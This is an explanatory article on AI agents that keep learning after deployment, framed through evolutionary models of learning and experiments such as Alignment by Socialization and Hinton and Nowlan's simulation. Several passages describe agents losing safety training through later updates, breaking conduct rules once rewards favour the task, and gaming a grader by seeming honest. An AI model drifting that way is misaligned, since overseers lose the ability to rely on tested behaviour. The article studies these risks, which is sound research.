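# Aligning AI agents that keep learning after deployment: what evolution and experiments show

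## How an AI agent goes on learning after its release

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening files, running commands and searching the web. Developers train and test an agent before releasing it, but instructions, corrections and experience can still change its behaviour afterwards. When such changes last, researchers call the process continual learning. It matters for engineering because an agent that learns on the job is more useful. It also matters for alignment, the effort to make the goals and behaviour of AI systems match what people intend, because an agent that has learned for months may no longer behave like the version its developer tested. Natural selection similarly shaped animals that learn, without controlling what each one learned.

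The example here is Claude Code, a coding assistant made by Anthropic. The model inside such an assistant is trained in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to users. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the outcomes, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The release checkpoint is the version that the developer tests after this training and deploys first. Suppose a small software firm installs the assistant in June 2026 and uses it every working day until December.

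### Context and persistent memory

An AI agent can learn from the text in its input while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. For example, on the first morning with an AI assistant, a programmer asks it to repair a failing test. The assistant reads a dozen files, tries a fix, gets an error message and tries again. All of that text accumulates in the context window, the input from which the model produces its output. According to Anthropic, the window holds the user's instructions, the files the assistant reads, its responses and some content the programmer never sees on screen. If the programmer mentions that the firm writes dates with the day first, the assistant will probably do so for the rest of the session.

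A remark in a conversation affects a coding assistant's later answers only temporarily. Several of Anthropic's models accept 1 million tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, and when a long session approaches the limit, the software replaces the conversation with a summary. It then rereads up to five recently modified files, leaving out the content of any that exceeds 5,000 tokens. A passing remark about dates may not survive. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents retain experience, describes such summarizing as irreversible and often lossy. The programmer can use one command to see the contents of the context window by category and another to empty it. Emptying it removes the remark's influence on later answers but doesn't change the code that the assistant has already written.

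Each new session begins with a fresh context window, and files carry knowledge over from earlier sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file. People using the assistant write standing instructions, for instance on coding style, and the assistant writes its own notes about build commands, past bugs and preferences it picks up from corrections, such as a date format. Note-taking is on by default, and the assistant chooses what to record. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever is less, into every conversation, and the assistant opens other files when it needs them.

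Such notes are persistent memory, which lasts until the assistant or a person changes it. They are stored as plain text on one machine, where the firm's staff can read, correct or delete them. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a more cautious design for Codex, a rival assistant. Codex's memory is off until the user turns it on, and the software writes its notes in the background once a conversation has been idle for a while. The user can open the files, but OpenAI advises against relying mainly on hand-editing to control the memory. One setting prevents the software from creating memories from conversations that used web searches or other outside material.

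Anyone can delete a note, but a mistaken one may do damage first. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) observes that when a stream of tasks shares one store, an update made for one task applies to all the tasks after it. A note can also remain in the store but have no effect, because the store has grown and the agent no longer retrieves it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. Even when the agent does retrieve a note, it may not follow it. Anthropic treats notes as context rather than enforced settings, and recommends blocking an action outright with a script that runs regardless of what the model decides.

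*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, offers a compact notation for all this. Let θₙ stand for the model's weights at stage n, sₙ for whatever the agent retains outside its weights, and eₙ for its new experience. Learning is then an update rule U:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

In the firm's assistant, six months of notes have changed s but not θ. Context changes neither unless the agent writes part of it down. If Anthropic puts a newer model behind the assistant in October, that model is a new release checkpoint, and it will work from summer notes written by the previous model.

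### Weight updates and forgetting

If the firm had chosen Composer, the coding model of the editor Cursor, the model's weights θ might have changed several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' exchanges with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and calculates an adjustment to all the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if there is no significant regression. A full round takes about five hours. The measured gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. The rate at which its edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

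A weight update outlasts the session and reaches everyone who uses the updated version. Nobody can read it like a written note. A developer who has kept an older version can restore it, but removing one lesson without affecting the rest is much harder. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains that once training has spread an experience across the weights, it is difficult to tell how far it extends or where it came from. However, the agent can use the lesson without looking anything up, and may apply it to cases unlike the one it learned from.

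Weight updates can also damage what the model learned earlier. When a neural network trains on new material, the training changes weights that its old abilities depend on, and those abilities can decline sharply. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Psychologists described it in small networks in 1989, and it remains the central obstacle in continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical research as a search for a balance between plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, and stability, the retention of old ones.

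The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that a model's safety training is stored, unprotected, in the same weights as everything else, so aggressive learning after release could gradually overwrite it. This argument is based on how networks store information and does not establish how often the loss occurs or how large it is. Some direct evidence comes from TRACE, a benchmark cited by Hou and colleagues, in which training on a sequence of new tasks eroded both instruction following and safety alignment. They also cite work showing that part of the measured loss is spurious, because the model still has the knowledge and has lost only a recoverable readiness to apply it to the task.

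In late 2026, context and text memory are everyday features of coding assistants. Companies also update models' weights from use, but in a narrow way: they collect the data, run the training themselves and test each version before release. Early in the year, Lawfare noted that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use as a human brain does. In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) still described the ordinary language model as trained once and then frozen. Researchers keep working on weight updates because learning through text has limits. In experiments in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning absorbed changed facts best, though noisy rewards easily disrupted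 it.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of continual learning as a service. A customer's software uses an ordinary chat interface. Behind it, the system saves each exchange with a score in a buffer. A separate training process draws random batches from the buffer to update an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The server loads each new adapter as training produces it, so the model improves while in use.

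Fallah and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, could obey a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them and changed tactics as Qwen improved. The attacker had lowered the untrained model's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. After 100 scenarios in five blocks, the best version with weight updates succeeded 75.2% of the time. A version that saw earlier examples in its context succeeded 24.1% of the time, no better than the untrained model. Forgetting was measured as the average drop from the best score on an earlier block to the final score on that block. The drop was 4.2 points with weight updates and 8.9 points with examples in context. With one of the training methods, keeping old exchanges for reuse for up to 25 updates improved results, but keeping them longer made training unstable. The experiment covered one small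 model on one task, and because all five blocks come from the same benchmark, the forgetting score doesn't show how the updates affected the model's other abilities.

Fan and colleagues had a model change its own weights without a training process. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its own graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and replace its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, and the software blocked every standard training method. Eight sessions included a final check on reserved problems. The model withdrew its edit in five of them and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. The unedited model tended to get stuck in loops, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit added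 0.5 to a single type of parameter throughout the network, after which fewer answers reached the length limit.

Smaller models of the same family did badly with the same tools. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and the 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem in its own tests before it withdrew. Even the large model's result falls short of lifelong learning, because each session started from the original weights and each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it.

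### Bounded and legible updates

How much a developer should worry depends partly on whether the agent stores its lessons in text or in weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the risks of such agents, adds two other properties, both matters of degree. Updates are bounded if they keep the agent within a set distance of its release checkpoint, and unbounded if it can drift arbitrarily far from the version that the developer tested. They are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and opaque otherwise.

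The idea of a bound is easy to get wrong. Write π₀ for the behaviour of the release checkpoint, πₙ for the agent's behaviour after n updates, and d for some measure of the difference between them. Bounded updating requires

d(πₙ, π₀) ≤ B for every n,

where B is the set distance. A limit on each step does not secure this, since a hundred steps of size δ can add up to a distance of 100δ. The training rule in *CLaaS* discourages large departures from the version that collected the data, but that version itself keeps moving, and nothing in the rule ties the agent to its starting point. The choice of d matters as well. Counting altered weights would be a poor measure: Fan and colleagues took their 27-billion model from 58.5% accuracy to zero by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong noise.

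Staff can read text notes and can return the agent to its release checkpoint by deleting them. Some agents instead store memory outside the weights as internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs, which people can hardly inspect or edit fact by fact. The self-edits of the 27-billion-parameter model are weight updates, but they take the form of short programs, so anyone can read which numbers changed, though not everything that follows from the change. Text files are also easy to copy, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals acquired by one agent could therefore spread to others more easily through files than through weights.

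### Evolution and training

In both animals and AI agents, a slow outer process builds an inner learner, which then learns from its own experience.

| | Animals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Natural selection over many generations | Training by a developer: pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| What the outer process favours | Traits that leave more surviving offspring | Outputs that score well on the training objective or reward function |
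| What the learner starts with | Genes, and the body and brain that develop from them | The weights of the release checkpoint |
| Inner learner | The individual animal | The deployed agent |
| Inner process | Learning during a lifetime | Learning after release, through context, persistent memory or weight updates |

An inherited disposition is a tendency that the outer process put in place before later learning began, such as a rat's dislike of bitter tastes or an assistant's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers dispute how far the mapping between animals and AI holds, and any conclusion about AI drawn from animals is an inference. One clear difference is that an agent that learns through weight updates changes the weights it inherited, while an animal's learning leaves its inherited genes unaltered. An agent that learns only through notes is closer to the animal, because its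 weights stay fixed. Another clear difference is that a developer can inspect an agent, stop its learning and restore an earlier version, while natural selection can do none of these things for an animal.

Comparing AI agents with animals raises two questions. The first is how far an inherited disposition still governs behaviour after a given amount and kind of later learning. The second is how a developer can limit what an agent learns, and how much useful learning that limit would prevent. In animals, any inborn limit on learning had to come from evolution, which made them ready to learn some things and resistant to learning others. A developer can build similar limits into an agent and can also intervene later, if someone notices that the agent has changed.

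## Mathematical models of what to build in and what to leave to learning

Evolution can give an animal a fixed response or the ability to learn one. Similarly, an AI developer can train a behaviour into an agent before release or leave the agent to learn it from later experience. Several mathematical models describe what this choice depends on and how long a built-in tendency lasts once learning begins. Most of them model animals or people rather than AI agents.

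### When learning pays

Imagine a bee in a meadow of blue and yellow flowers. Each day only one colour has much nectar, and on 80% of days it is blue. A bee that always flies to blue flowers is right 80% of the time, and this figure is the certainty of the fixed response. The bee could instead sample a few flowers each morning and go by what it finds. Sampling can mislead, since other insects may already have emptied the flowers it tries. The probability that the sample points to the right colour is the reliability of experience. If a day at the right flowers is worth 1 and a day at the wrong ones 0, learning pays when

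r > c + k,

where r is the reliability of experience, c the certainty of the fixed response and k the cost of learning.

Suppose learning reduces a bee's daily gain by 0.05. With a reliability of 0.9, the learning bee gains 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 a day on average, compared with 0.8 for the bee with the fixed response, so selection favours learning. With a reliability of 0.84, the learning bee gains only 0.79, so selection favours the fixed response even though experience is right more often than the fixed response.

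The rule grew out of the work of the behavioural ecologist David Stephens. It explains why environmental change can select both for and against learning, as Dunlap and Stephens (2016) point out it can in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*. A bee has nothing to learn about flower colour if blue flowers are always better, and what it learns soon becomes useless if the better colour changes every few minutes. Change favours learning when it lowers the certainty of the fixed response, and works against learning when it lowers the reliability of experience. In selection experiments on fruit flies, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, found that certainty and reliability together determined whether learning evolved.

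The drawbacks of learning can be hard to see. While a bee tries yellow flowers, it isn't feeding at blue ones, and Dunlap and Stephens argue that models should count such lost opportunities. The ability to learn may also have drawbacks of its own. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, cite work in which flies that had evolved to learn better competed less well for survival.

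The rule counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but one is often worse. Suppose the fixed response is right 80% of the time, keeping it when it is wrong causes a loss of 1, and abandoning it when it is right causes a loss of 10. Always keeping the fixed response then has an expected loss of 0.2. Following experience that is 90% reliable has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, even if learning itself causes no loss. For the same reason, a developer might want an agent to refuse certain dangerous requests whatever explanation the user gives, even if such explanations are usually honest.

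In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested the idea behind the rule on transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models. They likened training to evolution, and in-context learning to plasticity, the ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different conditions. For example, a water flea grows a protective helmet and a tail spine when it detects chemical traces of a predator, while a genetically identical flea in safe water does not.

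Ku and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on two tasks. In the first, the network saw ten points from a wave and had to predict another. The researchers varied how noisy the points were, which set how reliable the cues were, and how much the wave changed between training steps, which set how stable the environment was. The second task used 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. The network saw two labelled characters and had to give the label of a third, which was the same character as one of the two. It could copy the label from its input or recall it from its weights. The researchers varied how often the labels in the input were correct and how often the hidden labels changed during training.

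To find out which source a network relied on, they gave it inputs that contradicted what it was currently learning in training. Let E_w be the error of its answer measured against the training task, and E_c the error measured against the input. The score

S = E_w / (E_c + E_w)

is close to 1 for a network that follows its input and close to 0 for one that follows its weights.

The results largely matched the biological prediction. As the environment became more stable, the networks relied more on their weights, with a sharp shift when the task stopped changing. In changing environments with reliable cues, they relied on the input. The exception was that when labels in the input were always correct, the networks kept copying them even though the hidden labels never changed. Biologists would expect a stable environment to eliminate plasticity, because maintaining it uses resources. Ku and colleagues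 suggest that a transformer needs almost no resources to maintain in-context learning, or that memorising 1,623 labels was too hard to be worthwhile.

Difficulty also determined which method the networks learned first. On the character task, they began by copying and, if the labels never changed, gradually moved to memory. On the wave task with moderate stability, they began with a rough approximation in the weights and learned to use the input later. Cutting the number of characters to 100 made memorising easier, and the networks started with memory before switching to copying. So the difficulty of learning a method in training was what mattered for transformers, whereas biological models often stress the burden of maintaining it.

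The experiment used tiny networks on artificial tasks, and the researchers claim a similarity of function, not of mechanism. But it suggests why an agent might keep some dispositions in every context and abandon others. If training rewards the same behaviour in every context, the network can store that behaviour in its weights and ignore the input. If the right behaviour varies during training and the input reliably shows which behaviour is right, the network learns to follow the input, even when the input is misleading after release.

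### What a genome can specify

The bee example assumes that evolution can build in whichever response is better, but a genome has limited room for instructions. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each holding up to 2 bits, so it can store about 6 billion bits. The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Storing even one bit per synapse would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. A full wiring diagram would take far more, because specifying which of the 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to requires about 37 bits.

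The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). The genome cannot list every connection, but it can still encode much inborn behaviour, because a short rule can wire many cells in a repeating pattern. Zador argued that most animal behaviour owes more to inborn wiring than to clever learning, and that this wiring lets animals learn so quickly.

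Genes can also influence what an animal learns without specifying it. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) describes a model in which genes set what an animal attends to and how quickly its memories form and fade. Experience then builds most of the network of associations that guides its behaviour. For example, a memory might gain 1 unit of strength each time the animal sees an object, lose 0.1 units a minute, and become permanent at 4 units. The memory of an object seen every five minutes would then become permanent within 30 to 40 minutes, while the memory of one seen once an hour never would, because it would fade completely between sightings. These settings act like a statistical test that discards coincidences, and they work only if they suit how often important things appear in the animal's surroundings.

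In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that genes also cannot attach fear or pleasure directly to learned concepts such as death or family. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar because the signal from the tongue arrives at a predictable place. The location and pattern of brain activity for a learned concept may differ from person to person, so the genome has no way to find it. Turner concluded that most human values must arise from simpler inborn rewards combined with learning.

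One possible reply is that the genome doesn't need to find the concept. A crude inborn detector, such as one for face-like shapes, can direct a baby's attention and rewards, and learning can then build a richer concept around whatever triggers the detector. Turner's argument is compatible with this. It is still disputed how much of human motivation such detectors can explain and how accurately they can steer it.

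Developers are less constrained. A deployed agent starts with every weight in the release checkpoint, so it inherits learned concepts as well as dispositions. Pretraining usually teaches a model what people mean by honesty, and a developer can then fine-tune it on examples of honest and dishonest answers. But the examples are only a proxy for the concept. A model that learns to give answers that look honest to a grader would do as well on many of them as a model that learns to be honest.

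### The best reward for a limited learner

If evolution cannot specify every response, it can still specify what an animal finds rewarding. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) which reward function would serve evolution best. Fitness here means success in surviving and reproducing. The optimal reward function is

R\* = argmax_R 𝔼[F(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns to maximise R, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and the average 𝔼 covers the environments the agent might be born into as well as chance events during its life. In words: try every candidate reward function, let agents live and learn under each, and keep the one whose agents have the highest average fitness.

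Fitness itself is one of the candidate reward functions, so the best one must do at least as well. No reward function can do better than fitness for an agent with unlimited foresight and full knowledge of its environment, since such an agent, if rewarded for fitness, would choose the actions that maximise it. But real learners have short lives and limited foresight. An animal that felt a reward only when it had offspring would get almost no guidance on how to find food while young, and might starve before its first reward. Hunger and the pleasure of eating give real animals feedback every day.

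A creature can reach higher fitness when its reward differs from its fitness. Suppose that a creature lives for 30 steps and compares only the immediate rewards of its actions. It can eat a seed at every step, which adds 1 to its fitness, or walk two steps to a fruit tree and eat there on the third, which adds 10. If its reward equals the fitness it gains, walking brings 0 and a seed brings 1, so it eats only seeds and reaches a fitness of 30. If it also gets a reward of 2 for each step towards a tree, it walks from tree to tree and reaches a fitness of 100. A creature that could plan three steps ahead would go to the trees without the extra reward.

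In a place where the trees bear no fruit, the same extra reward would leave the creature with a fitness of 0 instead of 30. The best reward function depends on both the learner and its environment, so it may change when either does. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe an added difficulty when many agents learn at once. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so the best reward keeps changing while evolution selects for it.

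A gap between an animal's motives and its fitness may therefore compensate for the animal's limits rather than be an evolutionary failure. The analogy suggests a problem for AI agents that learn after release. A developer may reward an intermediate step, such as running tests before submitting code, because it helps a model of a given ability on typical tasks. Once the agent becomes more capable or works in an unusual setting, the resulting habit may no longer serve the developer's purpose.

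### When learners learn from one another

Built-in tendencies can also matter more over time if each learner learns only from the one before. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed such chains in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). Each learner starts with a prior, sees data produced by its predecessor, and uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior, the weight it now gives each hypothesis.

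Take two hypotheses, A and B, with a prior of 0.8 for A. Each learner adopts one of them and produces a single clue for its successor, which matches the adopted hypothesis 90% of the time. A learner that sees a clue for A gives A a posterior of

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97.

After a clue for B, the posterior for A is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

Now suppose that each learner samples from its posterior: after a clue for B, it adopts A with probability 0.31 and B with probability 0.69. If the predecessor held A, the learner adopts A with probability 0.906. If the predecessor held B, it adopts A with probability 0.374. Let x be the long-run share of learners that hold A. This share stays constant when

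x = 0.906x + 0.374(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.8, exactly the prior. A chain that starts with B reaches 0.37 after one generation and 0.77 after five. Griffiths and Kalish proved that this happens in general. However good the clues are, as long as they leave some doubt, a chain of samplers ends up reflecting the prior, and better clues only slow the process down.

If learners instead always pick the most likely hypothesis, the outcome depends on how reliable the clues are. When clues are 90% correct, each learner adopts whichever hypothesis the clue favours, so one transmission in ten changes the answer. These errors are equally common in both directions, so the share of learners choosing A settles at 0.5 and the prior has no lasting effect. When clues are only 70% correct, A still has a posterior of 0.63 after a clue for B, so every learner picks A and the share reaches 1.0 after one generation.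 The switch comes when clues are 80% correct, because a clue for B then exactly offsets the prior of 0.8 for A. For the same reason, a bee with free samples should ignore them if their reliability is below 0.8.

| How learners choose | Long-run share holding A, clues 90% correct | Long-run share holding A, clues 70% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the posterior | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pick the likeliest hypothesis | 0.5 | 1.0 |

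These results require that all learners have the same prior, know how reliable the clues are, follow Bayes' rule, and get their information only from the previous learner. Instances of one AI model that read each other's notes meet some of these conditions. They share weights, so they start with much the same tendencies, at least until the developer replaces the model. Each also depends on what earlier instances wrote. But a coding assistant also reads the code, runs tests and receives corrections from people, and its notes accumulate instead of passing through one instance at a time. It is also unclear whether a language model follows Bayes' rule, and whether its choices are closer to sampling or to picking the most likely answer.

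Outside corrections make a large difference. In the example with 90% correct clues, if B is true and one learner in five hears this from a reliable source and adopts B, the share of samplers holding A settles at about 0.52 instead of 0.8. The theory should therefore fit agents best on questions that no test or person checks, such as why a past attempt failed, when the only record is an unverified note. On those questions, passing notes along could bring back the model's original assumptions or exaggerate them.

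### Accumulated experience and later pressure

The chains of learners involve no rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), published in November, adds rewards in a model of AI agents. The model concerns a lineage, which is a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, all copies face the same situation and choose between a task action, which completes their assignment, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. For example, an assistant might have to choose between sending a document and withholding it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action produce m new copies each, and the others produce none.

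Let p be the probability that the environment rewards the task action, and f the share of copies that choose it. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

g(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. If p is 0.8, a copy that always chooses the task action succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage that divides its copies 80 to 20 survives, although each copy succeeds only 68% of the time. The advantage of dividing comes from the shared risk. If each copy faced its own independent customer, always choosing the task action would be best.

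Brennan and colleagues compared three policies. A task-only policy always completes the assignment. It does best in what they call a sandbox, where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, but it fails once people also reward good conduct. A fixed linear policy uses preset weights to balance the task's value against the rule's importance. If it gives the task any weight, a valuable enough task will make it break the rule almost every time, even where people never reward breaking it.

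The third policy learns. In each type of situation it chooses the task action with probability

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n),

where n is the number of times it has met that situation, k is the number of times the environment rewarded the task action there, and α and β express its prior. When people supply the rewards, the researchers call this learning socialization. With enough experience, the policy matches human rewards in every situation, including those where people never reward the task action. In a simulated environment with 144 situations, it overtook the best fixed linear policy after about 1,260 generations, or about nine encounters with each situation.

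The same learning can undo good conduct. Suppose that a learner has met a situation N times in which people rewarded only conduct, and then enters a sandbox that rewards only the task. After n further encounters, the probability that it breaks the rule is

(α + n) / (α + β + N + n).

This reaches one half after N + β − α sandbox encounters. If α and β are equal, reversing the disposition takes the same number of encounters as building it did, so socialization becomes harder to reverse as experience accumulates.

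A first violation comes much sooner. Early in the sandbox, the probability of a violation at the nth encounter is roughly n/N, and over n encounters they add up to about n²/2N. The typical wait for a first violation therefore grows only in proportion to the square root of N. The results below assume α = β = 1 and an evaluator who checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter. The learner with fading memory moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time.

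| Memory | Conduct lessons before the sandbox | Sandbox encounters until at least half the copies break the rule | Sandbox encounters until a first observed violation is likelier than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Fades | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Fades | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

If the evaluator checks many copies at once, a violation appears even earlier. For deeply socialized agents, checking 100 copies instead of one cuts the typical wait to about a tenth. Fading memory removes most of the protection, because reversal then takes at most seven encounters, however much socialization came before. However, an agent with fading memory adapts faster when people's judgments change.

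A developer can strengthen the inherited disposition by raising β, which has the same effect as adding conduct lessons before release. With β at 10,000 and 100 real lessons, reversal takes 10,099 sandbox encounters, and a first violation becomes likely after about 119. An infinite β amounts to a prohibition that no experience can change, which is dangerous if the rule is wrong. If people actually reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage under a prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average. A large finite β is hardly safer for a small deployment. With β at 10,000, 100 copies have a 0.1% chance of surviving 139 encounters, compared with 92% with β at 1. The researchers recommend prohibitions only for specific situations where the developer is sure that people never want the action.

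These death rates depend on the harsh assumption that copies choosing the unrewarded action leave no successors. When Brennan and colleagues let copies that refuse a rewarded task leave some successors, always obeying a rule could be the best policy even if people occasionally rewarded breaking it.

They also trained small neural networks to predict which action the environment would reward, then moved them to the sandbox after about 139 human-judged encounters with each situation. One network kept training on its whole history, a practice called replay. After 21 sandbox encounters per situation, its probability of breaking rules that people had always upheld was 0.12. For networks that trained only on the newest observation, that probability was above 0.97 after 3.5 encounters. Replay also preserved good conduct in networks that learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions,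 which lost it without replay.

Replay did not guarantee that a network would follow the rule in unfamiliar situations. When the researchers doubled the value of the task beyond the highest level in training, the reinforcement-trained network with replay broke the rule with a probability of 0.69, although it had never done so within the training range. The prediction-trained network with replay broke it with a probability of 0.09.

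Brennan and colleagues have not yet tested language models, though they propose an experiment that would. Their model leaves out agents that deceive or manipulate their evaluators, and agents that ask for guidance when the task and the rule conflict. If the results hold for language models, a company that updates an agent's weights with data from its use should keep mixing in old examples of good conduct, and should not assume that a long period without violations means the next one will not happen soon.

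## Simulations in which learners evolve

Learning helps the bee in the meadow because the better flower changes from day to day. Learning can also help where the right behaviour never changes, by making that behaviour easier for evolution to find. Researchers have studied this with simulated evolution, in which a computer keeps a population of artificial individuals, scores each one, and breeds the next generation mainly from those with high scores. Some of these simulations also give each individual an inherited evaluator, which guides its learning throughout its life.

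### How learning can guide evolution

The best-known simulation is in Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each individual has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. Only one pattern of connections is useful. A right gene sets its connection as that pattern requires, a wrong gene sets it the other way, and a learnable gene leaves it for the individual to set during its life. In the first generation of 1,000 individuals, each gene has a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being learnable.

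Every individual then gets 1,000 learning trials. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and it stops if the whole network matches the useful pattern. Its fitness is

F = 1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of trials left over. An individual that succeeds on trial 400 has 600 left and a fitness of 12.4. One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and a single wrong gene guarantees failure, because learning cannot change it. Fitter individuals are more likely to become parents, and each child combines genes from two parents.

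Without learnable genes, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and all but one have a fitness of 1. An individual with 19 right genes does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor individuals that are closer to the right combination. A generation of 1,000 random individuals has about a 0.1% chance of containing that combination, and 20 such generations have a 1.9% chance. Even if an individual had it, its children probably wouldn't, since they would get some wrong genes from the other parent. Hinton and Nowlan never saw evolution solve the problem without learning.

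Now take an individual with ten right genes and ten learnable ones. Its switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so its chance of success within 1,000 trials is

1 − (1 − 1/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62.

An individual with ten right genes and ten left to learn has an expected fitness of 7.87, according to *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993). With one more right gene and one fewer to learn, expected fitness rises 48% to 11.65. Learning therefore lets selection favor each additional right gene, even though without learning only an individual with every gene right would have higher fitness.

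| Learnable genes (all others right) | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 20.00 |
| 1 | Almost certain | 19.96 |
| 5 | Almost certain | 19.39 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.14 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

When Belew (1990) repeated the simulation in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, only about two individuals per generation succeeded at first, and most of their children inherited a wrong gene from the other parent. Then two successful individuals mated and produced children with no wrong genes. Within a few generations, their descendants had replaced most of the population. Right genes then began to replace learnable ones, because an individual with less to learn finishes sooner.

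Over many generations, a behaviour that every individual once had to learn can become partly or wholly inborn. Biologists call this process the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive to reproduce, and selection then favours descendants that need to learn less of it.

Parents in the simulation do not pass on what they learn, although the result resembles the inheritance of acquired traits, a theory associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. A parent that has found the right settings for ten switches passes on ten learnable genes, and its child has to find the settings again. The right genes spread only because individuals born with them leave more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan add that direct inheritance would require a hard computation, working backwards from the learned behaviour,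 through learning and development, to the genes that would produce it.

A related process, genetic assimilation, doesn't require learning. In 1953 the biologist Conrad Waddington exposed developing fruit flies to heat, which made some of them grow wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred from those flies and repeated the treatment over several generations, until the trait appeared in flies that had received no heat. The usual explanation is again selection. By choosing the flies that responded most readily, Waddington gathered gene variants that made the trait easier to produce, until heat was no longer necessary.

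Biologists disagree about how often either process happens in nature. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that their single spike of fitness was an extreme case. If partial solutions to most problems bring some benefit, evolution can improve them step by step without help from learning, and the Baldwin effect matters little.

AI developers can pass on acquired traits directly, as Cursor does each time it updates its coding model's weights. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) reports that inheriting learned traits can improve the evolution of simulated robots. A learned behaviour, including a mistaken one, may therefore become built into an AI agent after a single update, whereas the Baldwin effect needs many generations of selection.

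### Why some genes stay learnable

Hinton and Nowlan noticed that evolution in this simulation did not replace the last few learnable genes, and explained that a few trials are nearly always enough to set a few switches. Replacing the last learnable gene with a right one raises expected fitness from 19.96 to 20, or by about 0.2%. Learning exposes genetic differences to selection at the start but hides them later, because individuals with slightly different genes end up behaving the same way.

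Weak selection is only part of the explanation. Belew found that learnable genes levelled off at about 30% of the total and argued that they were still declining, extremely slowly, towards zero. Harvey showed that they need not decline at all. The first successful individual's learnable genes spread along with its right ones, so quickly that within about ten generations at least half of all genes in the population typically came from that individual.

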